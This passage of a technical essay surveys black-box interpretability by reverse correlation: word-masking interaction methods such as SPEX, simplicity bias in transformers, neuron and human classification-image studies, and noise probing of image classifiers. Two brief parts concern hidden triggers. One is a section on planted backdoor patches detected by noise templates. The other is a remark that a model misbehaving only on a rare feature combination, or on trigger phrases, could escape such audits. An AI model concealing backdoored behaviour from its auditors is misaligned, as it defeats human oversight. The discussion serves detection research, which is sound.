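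The problem gets worse as the reversing word gets rarer. If the word occurs in a fraction q of the inputs, the coefficient on x₁ is 1 − 2q and the simple rule is right with probability 1 − q. If it occurs in one text in 10,000, the simple rule is 99.99% accurate.

An investigator can find the interaction in natural data by checking which words appear in the examples the rule gets wrong. In 1,000 reviews, about 100 would contain "not", and the rule would fail on all of them. She could also construct a balanced set of sentences, but she would first have to suspect that negation matters. Drawing tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary is impractical, because "not good" would occur at two given positions only once in 2.5 billion draws.

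### Masking the words of one text

One way to reduce the size of the problem is to hide words in a single real text. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, however large the vocabulary, because each word is either shown or hidden. The Fourier expansion of the model's output over these versions describes how the words contribute, separately and together.

LIME, which the previous section linked to reverse correlation, can use these masked versions as its variations of the input. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison a form of LIME that treats versions with fewer masked words as closer to the original and gives most words a weight of zero. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the words as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them according to their Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution when the masked words are restored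 one by one, taken over all possible orders. In practice, SHAP estimates these values with a weighted regression that emphasises versions with nearly all or hardly any words masked.

A simpler measure, the Banzhaf value, is the average change in the output when one word is unmasked while the others are masked at random. Kang and colleagues show that it equals the first-order Fourier coefficient up to a constant factor. It is therefore the same response-weighted average as before, with random masks in place of random pixels.

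For negation, masking gives different first-order effects from those measured over a collection of reviews. Suppose that the classifier outputs −1 for "The film was not good", +1 when "not" is masked, and 0 whenever "good" is masked. The output averages zero over the two states of "not" whether "good" is visible or masked, so the Banzhaf value of "good" is 0. The value of "not" is −1, and the Shapley values are the same. "Not" therefore receives all the credit, whereas over the collection of reviews the quality word received all of it. Both are correct first-order descriptions of a classifier that handles negation, but they omit the interaction between the words.

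Kang and colleagues give a real example, the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". Masking "never" turns the classifier's prediction negative, because the remaining words, "Her acting fails to impress", are negative.

### Searching for interactions

For a text of 100 words, testing every set of up to five words would require estimating tens of millions of coefficients. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few are large and choosing masks that make those few identifiable.

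SPEX draws eight random masks and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs yields 256 numbers, each the sum of the coefficients of many different word sets. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. To find out which word set it belongs to, SPEX repeats the queries after switching a chosen group of words in every mask from visible to masked or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its words are in the switched group. Over many such groups, the pattern of signs identifies the word set. SPEX takes the groups from an error-correcting code, so it can often identify the word set even when some signs are wrong. It then subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other sums, which may leave further sums with a single large coefficient, and continues until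 it finds no more.

SPEX uses three independent sets of masks. For a text of 93 to 215 words, it uses 41 versions of each set, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. For a text of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, the total is 43,008. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but explaining a single output still takes tens of thousands.

Kang and colleagues tested the method by predicting a model's outputs on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. They report R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a description that always predicts the mean. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, for two sets of questions, HotpotQA and DROP. For Llama, they measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer.

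| Text | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

First-order descriptions captured about 60% of the variance on the reviews but did less well on the questions. Adding interactions improved the prediction everywhere, though only slightly on the DROP passages of this length. For reviews of more than 128 words, SPEX kept fewer coefficients on average than there were words.

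SHAP can score negatively on this test even when its values are computed correctly, because Shapley values are designed to add up to the output for the full text, not to predict the outputs for masked versions. SHAP's regression also gives more weight to texts with almost all or almost none of their words masked, while the test used texts with about half masked. Some of the poor score may therefore come from fitting a description on one input distribution and testing it on another.

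*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by using a further regularity. In film reviews and image captions, when a set of three words had a large coefficient, most of the pairs within it usually did too. On the paper's measure, more than 80% of the sets formed by leaving out one word also had coefficients among the largest.

ProxySPEX masks words at random, queries the model, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they are good at building larger interactions from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees, without further queries to the language model. Keeping about 200 of these coefficients loses almost no accuracy. For n words, the method uses α·n·log₂n queries, with α between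 2 and 8 in the experiments, so 100 words require between 1,300 and 5,300 queries. According to Butler and colleagues, it matches the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

The shortcut fails when inputs interact but smaller subsets of them have no effect of their own. In a simulation with ten random five-way interactions and no smaller ones, the boosted trees did poorly. The balanced negation example is a small case of the same problem, since the pair has a coefficient of 1 and each word alone has a coefficient of zero. A rule that requires five words to appear together is less of a problem, because its expansion contains every subset of the five with a coefficient of the same size.

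### Whether masked text is a fair probe

Users would not write a review with half its words replaced by a marker for unknown words. The model may respond to the markers as well as to the absence of the original words, so a description fitted to such texts might not apply to complete ones.

The reported accuracies don't settle this, because both SPEX papers measure them on masked text. The number of masked words also varies little. If each of 256 words has an even chance of being masked, the number masked has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8, so nearly every test text lacks between 100 and 156 words. A description could score well on these texts and still be wrong about the review with only three words missing. LIME partly corrects for this by giving more weight to lightly masked versions, but those still aren't natural sentences.

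Some of the evidence concerns complete or nearly complete texts. Both groups also masked only the words that their descriptions ranked as most influential. On long texts, masking the words chosen by methods that account for interactions generally changed the output more than masking those chosen by first-order methods. In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of them than the other interaction methods did. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences.

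Kang and colleagues ran the most direct check, using a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. They asked models whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The last sentence before the question gives one more reason not to pull it, which is that doing so may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SHAP gave many of the words in that sentence positive values, whereas SPEX gave many of them negative values. When the researchers deleted the sentence, which leaves a natural text, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This agrees with the negative values SPEX obtained from masked probes, though the check covers only a single prompt.

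Another approach is to reword the text instead of masking it. MIT News' *How neural networks think* describes a method that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola presented in 2017. They could not copy the methods used for images because, as Jaakkola put it, "I can't just do a simple randomization." They trained a network to compress and reconstruct sentences, and it assigned a probability to alternatives for each word. For "She gasped in surprise", it would rate "She squealed in surprise" as likely and "She gasped in coffee" as very unlikely. They submitted the likely variants to a black-box system and analysed which input changes went with which output changes.

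The method found dependencies that a user could encounter in practice. A translation system rendered "dancer" in "The dancer is charming" as the feminine "danseuse", and the choice depended as much on "charming" as on "dancer". A deliberately weak dialogue system answered "I don't know" to any sentence that began with a word such as "who" or "what".

When the second network rewords the inputs, it also determines their distribution, and it tends to produce words that commonly go together. This brings back the correlations between words that random masks remove, so the effects of individual words are hard to separate. The reworded inputs also rarely contain unusual combinations, so an interaction that depends on one may never show up.

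### Do transformers favour simple functions?

In the worst case, a function of n features needs all 2ⁿ coefficients, and no low-order summary is useful. The standard example is parity, the function that indicates whether a binary string has an even number of ones, because its only nonzero coefficient is of order n. There is reason to think that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, tend towards functions that are easier to summarise.

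The argument concerns a function's sensitivity at an input, which is the number of features that would change the output if flipped individually. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over uniformly random inputs. For parity on n features it is n, because flipping any feature changes the output. It is 1 for a function that copies the first feature, and it grows roughly as √n for a majority vote.

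For functions with outputs ±1, average sensitivity equals Σ|S| f̂(S)², where |S| is the number of features in S. The squared coefficients sum to 1, so average sensitivity is the average order of the terms, with each term weighted by its squared coefficient. A function with low average sensitivity therefore cannot have much weight at high orders. If the average sensitivity is 2, for example, terms of order ten and above hold at most 2/10, or 20%, of the weight.

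*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares transformers with random weights to LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. With weights drawn uniformly, the transformers were far more likely to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. On long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum of the training loss, where slight changes to the weights spoil the fit, and training is unlikely to end there.

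Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a related result about individual inputs. Once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it on long strings. The prevalence of simple functions does not explain this bias, since a Boolean function chosen at random has even one such input only about 63% of the time. In experiments, the low sensitivity persisted after training, and transformers trained on parity did not reach parity's sensitivity profile.

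The theorem has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. It also rules out the function that copies the first bit, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. For strings of length N, the theorem guarantees N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) insensitive inputs, where D is the network's width and L its number of layers. For GPT-2 small (D = 768, L = 12), this is about N²⁷. That exceeds the total number of binary strings until N passes 200, so the guarantee cannot apply to shorter strings.

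Measurements on trained language models are therefore more informative. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) estimated upper bounds on the weight at high orders for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, with 256 input tokens. They used noise stability, which measures how little the output changes when every input receives some noise at once. For terms above roughly order 15, all four bounds were at most 0.02 of the total weight. Bounds based on average sensitivity were looser, up to 0.19 for RoBERTa. They also found that every token had some influence, but a few, above all the first and the last, had much more than the others.

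These results make it plausible that a summary with a moderate number of low-order terms can describe a language model's average behaviour, as SPEX found for individual texts. They do not support keeping only first-order terms, because negation is a second-order interaction. Its average sensitivity is only 2, so a model can handle negation well with almost no weight at order 15.

Sensitivity is also averaged over inputs, so rare behaviours hardly affect it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 particular features are all present. Just one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations triggers the behaviour, and the average sensitivity is about 0.00004. The model is extremely simple by this measure, and the summary "it never misbehaves" is right for every other combination, but it misses the only case of misbehaviour.

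## Neurons and human observers: white noise against natural stimuli

Physiologists had to choose between noise and natural inputs long before language models existed. They could show both to the same nerve cell, fit a model to the cell's responses to one, and test the model's predictions on the other. Psychologists have since used noise to study people, but those results are harder to check.

### From hearing to vision

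In de Boer and Kuyper's work on hearing, the stimulus was a single signal that varied over time. An image varies at every point, so in vision the average stimulus before a spike is an image. It estimates the cell's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark to which the cell responds. Ringach and Shapley describe how Erich Sutter obtained such images from a cat's visual cortex in 1975. He recorded the changing position of a dot on one tape and the cell's spikes on another, then played the tapes back with a short delay between them. Each spike triggered a camera, so the film added up the stimuli that had preceded the spikes. The pictures showed the same elongated light and dark regions that Hubel and Wiesel had described. In 1982 Hida and Naka used noise on the catfish retina and found asymmetries in receptive fields that nobody had been able to observe before.

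Ringach and Shapley limit the method to neurons that act as transducers, meaning their activity follows the stimulus. The method does not apply to cells whose response depends on memory or decisions.

Within that limit, noise can give accurate models. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) gives an example from a guinea pig's retina. The experimenters shone a spot of light on the receptive field of one ganglion cell, the type of cell that sends the retina's output to the brain, and varied the spot's brightness as Gaussian noise. They used 100 seconds of responses to estimate a filter and the curve that turns the filter's output into a firing rate. The model explained 81% of the variance in the cell's response to new noise of the same kind.

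Carandini and colleagues expect this accuracy to drop quickly if almost anything about the test stimulus changes. Higher contrast, for instance, makes the cell's filter weaker and shorter, so each contrast needs its own filter. In a film of a natural scene, the contrast changes constantly. Some measurements suggest that the filter adjusts to these changes within a tenth of a second, others that it takes several seconds.

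### Retinal models tested on natural scenes

In *Testing the generalizability of basic receptive field models of retinal function*, Heitman (2016) ran this test on the retinas of three macaques. He analysed 256 parasol cells, a major type of ganglion cell in primates. Of these, 75 were ON cells, which respond when light gets brighter, and 181 were OFF cells, which respond when it gets darker.

The white noise was a flickering grid of random light and dark squares. For the natural stimulus, Heitman used 3,600 images, made by flipping 900 photographs in various ways. Each stayed on the screen for one second and moved slightly, following eye movements that other researchers had recorded from awake monkeys. The model had about 220 parameters. It passed the stimulus through one filter, converted the result into a firing rate with an exponential function, and let each spike raise or lower the chance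 of further spikes over the next tenth of a second.

Natural scenes made the cells fire in long bursts separated by silence, while noise produced briefer and weaker changes in firing. To compare the two fairly, Heitman divided the variance the model explained by the variance that one half of the repeated recordings explained in the other half. A second score was based on likelihood. On both scores, a model fitted to noise predicted responses to new noise well but responses to natural scenes much less accurately.

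Brightness could account for part of this failure, because the natural images were on average less than half as bright as the noise and the retina adjusts to the light level. Heitman therefore refitted the model to natural scenes and tested it on other natural scenes. The predictions improved but were still much worse than those of a model fitted to noise and tested on noise. This second failure is more serious, because the brightness and kind of stimulus were the same in fitting and testing. Lack of data is also unlikely to be the cause, since the natural fit used an hour of recording against half an hour for noise, and Heitman excluded cells whose fits were still improving substantially in the second half of the data.

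He then tried to repair the model by letting it apply a curve to each pixel before the filter and a more flexible curve after it, but this helped only marginally. Adding the influence of neighbouring cells did not close the gap between noise and natural scenes, and neither did adding a detailed simulation of the cones, the light-sensitive cells at the start of the pathway. A model with a single filter near its start therefore seems to have the wrong form for these cells under natural stimulation.

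One possible reason is that a receptive field can contain subunits, small regions that each process the light before the cell adds up their outputs. Suppose half of an ON cell's receptive field gets brighter and the other half gets darker by the same amount. In a single filter that weights both halves equally, the changes cancel out, so the filter predicts no response. But if the subunits pass on increases in light and block decreases, the cell will respond.

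Heitman suggests that white noise changes the firing rate only modestly and may keep the cells in a range where they behave almost linearly. This fits the theory, since a random image rarely resembles a filter closely. The noise model's good score on noise therefore showed mainly that noise seldom produced complicated responses, and was weak evidence that the cells were simple.

### Visual cortex

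*Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (David, Vinje and Gallant, 2004) is the best-known comparison of artificial and natural stimuli in the primary visual cortex (V1). David, Vinje and Gallant showed awake macaques a rapid sequence of striped patterns called gratings and a stimulus with the statistics of natural vision. They fitted a nonlinear receptive field model to the responses to each stimulus and found that the structure of the receptive fields depended on the stimulus.

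Fitting to natural stimuli does not guarantee a good model. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, recorded from 72 V1 neurons in two macaques watching films that imitated what the eye receives as it moves around a scene. They used about 90% of each neuron's data to fit two models and the rest to test them. The first model was a linear filter on the pixels, followed by a threshold. The second measured how much of each stripe width and orientation the image contained, ignoring where the light and dark stripes fell, and then applied a linear filter to those measurements.

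The pixel model predicted 21% of the variance that was not noise, and the second model predicted 40%. Both used the same films and recordings, so the whole gain came from measuring better features of the image. Many V1 neurons are complex cells, which respond to a striped pattern wherever the stripes fall within the receptive field, so the average effect of any one pixel on their responses is close to zero.

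### The dispute of 2005

Two opposing essays in *Nature Neuroscience* set out the choice between artificial and natural stimuli. Rust and Movshon (2005) agree that a theory of vision must predict responses to natural scenes, but they consider it "fraught with difficulty" to use photographs and films as the main tool for discovering how the visual system works. An experimenter can change one property of an artificial stimulus at a time to test a particular hypothesis about it, whereas hundreds of properties change together in a photograph. Movshon restated this position at a later Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, arguing that although vision evolved for the natural world, researchers need not study it with natural images.

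Natural films contain very little of some patterns, and full whitening would have greatly amplified the noise in those parts of David and Gallant's estimate. They therefore set the weights for those patterns to zero and shrank other uncertain weights. A zero in the resulting map may mean that the neuron ignores a pattern, or only that the films hardly contained it.

Later modelling work strengthens Rust and Movshon's case. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* studies masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Simple artificial stimuli exposed a fault in a standard vision model's account of masking and suggested a correction. The corrected model remained competitive on a large database of natural images. The original model had performed well on natural images despite the fault, so testing on them had not been enough to reveal it.

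Felsen and Dan (2005), by contrast, argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* that understanding how the brain processes what an animal encounters requires knowing both the natural stimuli and how neurons respond to them. The reason is that experimenters design artificial stimuli around mechanisms they already suspect, while a natural scene may engage others. Heitman's result is a good example, because more tests on noise would never have shown that the model was inadequate.

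Experimenters can also combine control with natural structure. Felsen and colleagues (2005) compared how sensitive V1 neurons were to visual features in natural images, random stimuli, and two hybrids. One hybrid kept the natural amounts of each stripe width and orientation but not the natural alignment that produces edges, while the other kept the alignment but not the amounts. Comparing all four indicates which natural property affects the neurons' sensitivity.

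Texture experiments use the same idea. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes a program that measures statistics of a photograph, then adjusts white noise step by step until it has the same statistics. An image that matches only the amounts of each stripe width and orientation still looks like noise, but one that also matches how these occur together often looks like the original texture. According to *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, V1 neurons fire equally to both kinds of image on average, whereas neurons in V2, the next area along, fire more to the naturalistic kind. An investigator who used only noise would miss this difference.

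The two sides agreed more than their essays suggest. Rust and Dan both co-wrote Carandini and colleagues' review, published the same year, which calls predicting responses to arbitrary stimuli the ultimate test. Natural scenes are good for showing that a model is wrong, and controlled stimuli are good for finding out why.

### A changed neuron or a changed fit

Mineault pointed out that a neuron's filter can differ between noise and natural scenes without the neuron having adapted. Sharpee and Victor (2008), in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, call the difference an apparent change and attribute it to nonlinearity. They compared receptive fields under two sets of stimuli with the same averages and pairwise correlations, so neither could explain a difference. *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* argues instead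 that the filters themselves adjust to the stimuli and so convey more information.

In Heitman's refitting experiment, a model refitted to natural scenes described a parasol cell's responses to those scenes less well than the noise model described its responses to noise. If the cell had merely changed its filter for natural scenes, the two models should have done about equally well. Some of the difference between the two fits may therefore come from imposing a single filter on a cell that does not work that way.

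Timing provides another test of whether the neuron itself has changed. If its response is a fixed function of the last fraction of a second of the stimulus, the best fit changes as soon as the stimulus does. A fit that keeps drifting for several seconds after a change in contrast is evidence that the neuron has changed. Carandini and colleagues cite measurements on slower timescales that point to this kind of adaptation.

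Contrast can also confuse the comparison, because it affects the filter by itself. In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) therefore matched the overall contrast of Gaussian noise and natural scenes before comparing models of neurons in cat V1.

Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, modelled ganglion cells with artificial neural networks and concluded that the retina adapts to the statistics of natural scenes. A network can represent many functions that a single filter cannot, so the apparent change is less likely to be an artefact of fitting. It could still be one, because two imperfect fits to the same function can differ.

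### Classification images from people

Psychologists use reverse correlation to find out what people look for in a face. *Visualising mental representations* (2017), a primer on the method, describes the usual experiment. A participant sees two versions of the same average face, one with a random pattern added and the other usually with the negative of that pattern. She chooses the one that looks, say, more trustworthy, and repeats this 300 to 1,000 times with new patterns. The experimenter averages the patterns she chose and adds the result to the original face to get a classification image. When each rejected pattern is the negative of the chosen one, the average of the chosen patterns is half the difference between that average and the average of the rejected patterns. The calculation is the same as for a neuron, with choices in place of spikes.

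The experimenter does not have to guess which features matter. In a study of dominance, the image of a dominant face had strong contrast around its outline, while the submissive face almost blended into the background. An experimenter who varied only eyes and mouths would probably have missed this. The method may also reveal associations that participants were not asked about. If Dutch participants asked to choose the more Moroccan-looking face tend to choose the one that looks slightly more criminal, the average of their chosen faces will look criminal too.

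Pure white noise is impractical for this purpose. Gosselin and Schyns asked people whether they saw the letter S in 50-by-50 grids of random pixels that contained no letter. An S emerged from the average, but it took 20,000 trials. A study of facial expressions that added white noise to a face needed 12,000 trials per participant. Most social psychologists therefore build the noise from patches of light and dark waves, which reduces each pattern to 4,092 numbers. These waves cannot represent some features, so studies that use them cannot find those features. The choice of face also matters, since a face with a closed mouth makes it hard to discover that people look for an open one.

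With 4,092 numbers and at most 1,000 trials, one person's classification image is still mostly noise. Suppose that the numbers vary independently with equal variance and that a participant always chooses the pattern closer to one fixed template. The correlation between the average chosen pattern and the template would be only about 0.37 after 1,000 trials and 0.21 after 300. Real participants are less consistent. The classification image will still look like a face, because the experimenter has added the average pattern to a picture of a face.

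Scaling can hide the problem further. The average pattern is very faint, so the experimenter increases its contrast before adding it to the face. If she scales each participant's pattern separately, someone who answered at random gets an image as vivid as that of someone with a clear template. Using one scaling factor for everybody keeps the random participant's image close to the original face.

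### False positives from the second stage

Researchers commonly interpret the images by averaging them within each of two groups and asking new people to rate the two averages. If the raters find one face more criminal-looking, the researchers conclude that the groups have different mental images.

This two-stage procedure produces too many false positives. Even if the groups have the same mental image on average, the faces generated from their choices will differ slightly, because the groups consist of different people who chose inconsistently. All the raters then judge the same two faces and can agree about a difference that arose by chance. An ordinary statistical test on the ratings shows whether new raters would see the difference, but not whether new participants would produce it.

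The error can be large. Suppose each rater scores both faces, and chance differences between the faces have a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the raters' individual difference scores. A test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate will then have a rate of about 25% with 20 raters, just over 50% with 100 and about 75% with 400. More raters make the error worse because the test can then detect smaller chance differences between the faces. The remedy is to have raters judge each participant's own image and to treat the participants as the sample. This requires many participants because the individual images are so noisy.

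### Breeding noise instead of averaging it

*A genetic algorithm to uncover internal representations in biological and artificial brains* (Maiello, Storrs and colleagues, 2022) lists other drawbacks of averaging noise. Averaging converges slowly, produces blurred images, and cannot separate competing representations. For instance, if a participant accepts two shapes of the digit 7, the average mixes them, just as it mixes the filters of a neuron that has several.

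Their alternative treats the noise images as a population. The participant reports which images seem to contain the target, and the program crossbreeds those to produce the next generation, so later trials concentrate on patterns that resemble the target. Maiello and colleagues report that this converges faster than averaging, gives sharper images and can recover competing representations. They present these results in a conference abstract and do not quantify the improvement.

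A sharper image is not necessarily more accurate. In a small population, an accidental detail in a successful early image can spread to its descendants even if the participant never cared about it. Each generation also depends on earlier answers, so the inputs are no longer a sample from a fixed distribution, and the guarantees for averages over noise no longer apply. The final image is an example of what the participant accepts, not a map of how much each pixel matters. Maiello and colleagues had one independent check, in which image classifiers correctly identified the digit a participant had been thinking of from the image she had bred. That check works for digits because the right answer is known, but nobody has a correct picture of a trustworthy face to compare with the result.

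## Experiments on image classifiers

Reverse correlation is easier with an image classifier than with a person, because a classifier can label a million noise images within minutes and the investigator can compare the resulting templates with the classifier's labels for real photographs. Newer methods probe classifiers with generated pictures instead of noise, and the results of the noise experiments help explain why.

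### A million noise images

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) first trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same local filters across the whole image, and this one labelled 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They then submitted one million white-noise images and grouped them by the label the network returned. The average of all images labelled "3" became the template for 3, and likewise for the other digits. The method uses only labels, so it works with the strictest black-box access.

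The templates for 0 to 7 are easy to recognise. When Borji and Lin gave the network all ten templates, it labelled nine correctly and labelled the template for 8 as a 2.

The network labelled most of the noise images "8", perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. This imbalance weakens the template for 8, because the average of the ten templates, weighted by how often each label occurs, must equal the mean of all the noise images. If 90% of the images were labelled "8", the template for 8 would differ from that mean only a ninth as much as the average of the other images does, and in the opposite direction. The network also has no "none of these" option, so its label for noise may reveal little about how it classifies real digits.

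To find out how much information the templates contain, Borji and Lin used them as a classifier. They multiplied each test image by each template, pixel by pixel, added up the products and chose the class whose template gave the largest sum. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. For comparison, they used the average training image of each class as a template.

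| Template | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, white noise | 25.8% | 23.71% |
| Convolutional network, structured noise | 35.5% | 21.67% |
| Logistic regression, white noise | 47.6% | – |
| Average training image | 63.1% | 28.69% |
| Logistic regression, trained weights | 83.8% | – |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |

Logistic regression is a much simpler classifier that gives each pixel one weight per class and picks the class with the largest weighted sum. It labelled 92.46% of the test digits correctly. Its noise templates do not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many digits correctly as the recognisable templates from the convolutional network. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does, because the networks' templates make sense to people. The scores are a reason for caution, since a recognisable template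 can still predict badly. Another possible explanation is that local filters produce smooth templates, whereas logistic regression weights individual pixels by how well they separate one digit from the others.

The logistic regression result also shows that noise has limits even in a nearly ideal case. The classifier only adds up weighted pixels, but with ten classes each label depends on ten sets of weights, and the average for one label mixes them. This mixing and sampling error may account for much of the gap between 47.6% and the 83.8% that the trained weights achieve. Noise worked much better on single units in the first layer of the convolutional networks. Each of these units has one filter, as the filter-recovery theorem requires, and the response-weighted averages matched the trained filters. However, computing these averages requires reading the units' activations, which black-box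 access does not allow.

### Accuracy and agreement with the network

The percentages in the table measure how often a template gives the true label, whereas faithfulness is about how often it gives the network's label. On MNIST the two rates are nearly the same because the convolutional network was wrong on only 0.8% of the test digits, so the noise templates must agree with it on between 25.0% and 26.6% of them. The two rates can differ widely for a less accurate network. If a network is right on 80% of images and a template on 24%, they could agree on as few as 4% or as many as 44%.

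The average training images also show that agreement with a network is not enough to establish that a description has captured anything particular to it. They are computed without querying the convolutional network, yet they agree with it on at least 62.3% of the digits, far more than its own noise templates do. They predict its labels because both are usually right. To test whether a description has captured something particular to this network, one would have to look at the roughly 80 of the 10,000 test digits that the network gets wrong.

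Another way to test a template is to add it to an image and see whether the network's label changes. Borji and Lin blended digits with templates, using 20% digit and 80% template. The network then returned the template's label 21.4% of the time, about twice the chance rate. When they blended in the average training digit instead, the network returned the intended label 99.4% of the time. The noise templates contain something the network responds to, but it has only a weak influence on how the network classifies digits.

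### Noise with some structure

To reduce the number of images needed, Borji and Lin gave the noise some of the structure of real images. They described each MNIST training digit as a sum of 960 small striped patches, found 250 combinations of these that accounted for 96.1% of the variation, and mixed the combinations at random. With a million such images, the MNIST score rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 23.71% to 21.67%, although Borji and Lin judged that the new templates looked more like their classes, so this was another case where templates looked better without predicting better.

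Two image generators trained on MNIST reduced the number of images needed more drastically. Their training was stopped after two passes through the data so that their outputs contained only faint digits. About 100 of these images produced recognisable templates, compared with about 10,000 for white noise. Some of the templates' resemblance to digits must come from the generators. If every image contains a faint digit and the network sorts the images correctly, the average of the images in each class will look like a digit whatever features the network used.

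The method did worst on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Borji and Lin tested seven pretrained ImageNet networks with one million structured-noise images derived from CIFAR-10. To save computation, they kept the images at 32 by 32 pixels, although the networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224. The best templates came from ResNet152, a large convolutional network, and correctly classified 0.18% of the 50,000 validation photographs, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

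ResNet152 assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes, so those classes had no template. SqueezeNet, a smaller network, put all one million images into one class. Borji and Lin expect more samples to help, but the number needed could be very large. By the rule of three, a class that never appears in a million independent probes has a rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Collecting 1,000 examples of it would take more than 300 million probes.

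### A flaw that clean images do not reveal

Testing with noise did reveal one kind of fault that ordinary testing would miss. Borji and Lin took half of the zeros in the MNIST training set, put a small x-shaped patch in the top left corner of each and relabelled them as 1. A network trained on this set performed almost perfectly on clean test digits but misclassified zeros with the patch as ones. Clean digits could not have exposed this fault because none of them contains the patch.

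The noise templates from this network still looked like those from the normal one, except for a strong new spot at the patch's location. Borji and Lin got similar results when they planted a c-shaped patch on eights relabelled as nines, or an H on CIFAR-10 birds relabelled as cats. They also computed the average gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, which requires access to the weights. The gradient showed only a faint trace at the same location.

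Noise can reveal a patch because each partial match pushes the network slightly towards the wrong label. Partial matches to a trigger phrase may have no such effect, so the method may not work on the planted behaviours in language models discussed later. The patches were also easy to find because they always occupied the same position, the networks were small, and the researchers knew where to look.

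### Noise and bubbles on other kinds of data

The same procedure works on any classifier whose inputs one can perturb. *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis* applies it to classifiers that detect sleep deprivation from voice recordings. The researchers compared the average noise probe labelled "after deprivation" with the average labelled "before deprivation". They limited the noise to the main directions in which the input data vary, which made the search efficient enough that each classifier needed only 9,800 to 20,000 probes.

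The developers of this version of reverse correlation had earlier demonstrated it on three classifiers: a convolutional network for handwritten digits, a classifier that distinguished speech from music, and a classifier that identified sleep stages from neurophysiological recordings. They found the resulting features easy to interpret in all three cases, and reported that the method could match the best existing ways of interpreting convolutional networks.

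Experiments on image classifiers have used two kinds of disturbance. Additive noise changes the value of every input component. "Bubbles" multiply the input by a random mask that leaves only some parts visible, which shows the investigator which parts the classifier needs. *Troubles with bubbles* (Murray and Gold, 2004) proves that bubbles recover much less information than additive noise does for noisy linear observers, which add random error to a weighted sum of the input and compare the result with a threshold.

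Suppose a system responds to the sum of wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and wᵢ its weight. The bubbles method masks pixels at random and averages the masks, weighted by the response. This recovers the products wᵢsᵢ, which are zero wherever the image is black. Additive noise recovers wᵢ at every pixel. On an MNIST digit with a black background, bubbles would therefore miss the planted patch in the corner, which noise found. But bubbles keep the probes close to real examples, so they can show which parts of a real digit matter to a nonlinear network.

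### Natural examples against synthetic images

Another way to describe part of a network is to show what it responds to most strongly. Feature visualisation does this by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a chosen unit's response. The method needs gradients, so it is not black-box. But researchers have tested faithfulness directly by comparing whether the resulting synthetic images or natural ones better help people predict the network's behaviour.

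In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied units in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They showed participants several images that strongly activated a unit and several that activated it very little. These references were either synthetic images or photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.

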